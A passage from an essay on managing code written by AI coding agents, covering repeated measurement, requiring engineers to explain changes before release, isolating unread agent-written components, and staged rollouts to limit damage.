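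When scores vary between runs, a team that picks its models and settings after one or two trials is mostly choosing by luck, so it needs to repeat the measurements. Luu had an agent speed up some code with and without a popular setting that makes it write tersely. After two runs, the terse setting looked about 69% cheaper. After 50, it was 26% cheaper, and on two other tasks it probably made the results worse.

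### Explaining a change before releasing it

A team can also make human understanding a condition of release. The engineer responsible would explain to a colleague, without reading from the agent's summary, what data the change touches, what happens when it fails, and why it is built this way. Even without a test for it, either of them might notice that the invoice service never compares the owner with the customer.

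This requirement can be gamed like any other, since an engineer can memorize the agent's explanation in a few minutes. Answers to questions about consequences are harder to fake. A colleague might ask what the service would do if two customers merged their accounts, then run it to check the answer. Or, as in mutation testing, the colleague could plant a fault in a copy of the change, but ask the engineer rather than the test suite to find it, much as Oertel and colleagues did in their experiment.

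Requiring engineers to understand the code takes reading time. In the earlier example, five engineers could read only 40% of the lines their agents added each day. A team in that position must slow the agents down, spend more time reading, or decide which 60% can safely go unread. It should start by reading the code that handles permissions, payments and deletion.

### Confining the code nobody reads

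The rest of the code should go where its failures do little harm. For the invoice service, an engineer could write or carefully read 100 lines that sign the customer in, fetch the invoice and check the owner. After those checks, the service would pass that single invoice to a component nobody has read, which lays it out as a document and returns it. The component would have no access to the database or the network. It could produce an ugly page or print the wrong total, but it couldn't look up anyone else's invoice. Reading the 100 lines takes half an hour, and agents can replace the component as often as needed.

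The boundary has to work in practice. If the component keeps running between customers and holds old invoices in memory, it could give one customer the previous customer's document. Starting a fresh copy for every request prevents this but makes each request slower. Written instructions to an agent can't replace technical limits. During the Bun port, some tests used up the machine's connections and disk. Sumner said they needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and used operating-system controls to cap memory and processor use. Those controls didn't cover the disk, so the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

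Confinement works best for parts that are naturally separate, such as report layouts, internal dashboards and one-off data conversions. It does little for a change that affects the whole system, like a new tax rule, or for software that other programs depend on, like Bun's runtime. For such code, a team can limit the damage by releasing to a few customers first, which Luu also recommends as a source of feedback. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the service gets a million requests a day. A release to 1% of customers would produce about one failure a day instead of 100. The team still has to notice that failure and be able to undo it, which is possible for a wrong total but not for an invoice that a stranger has already read.
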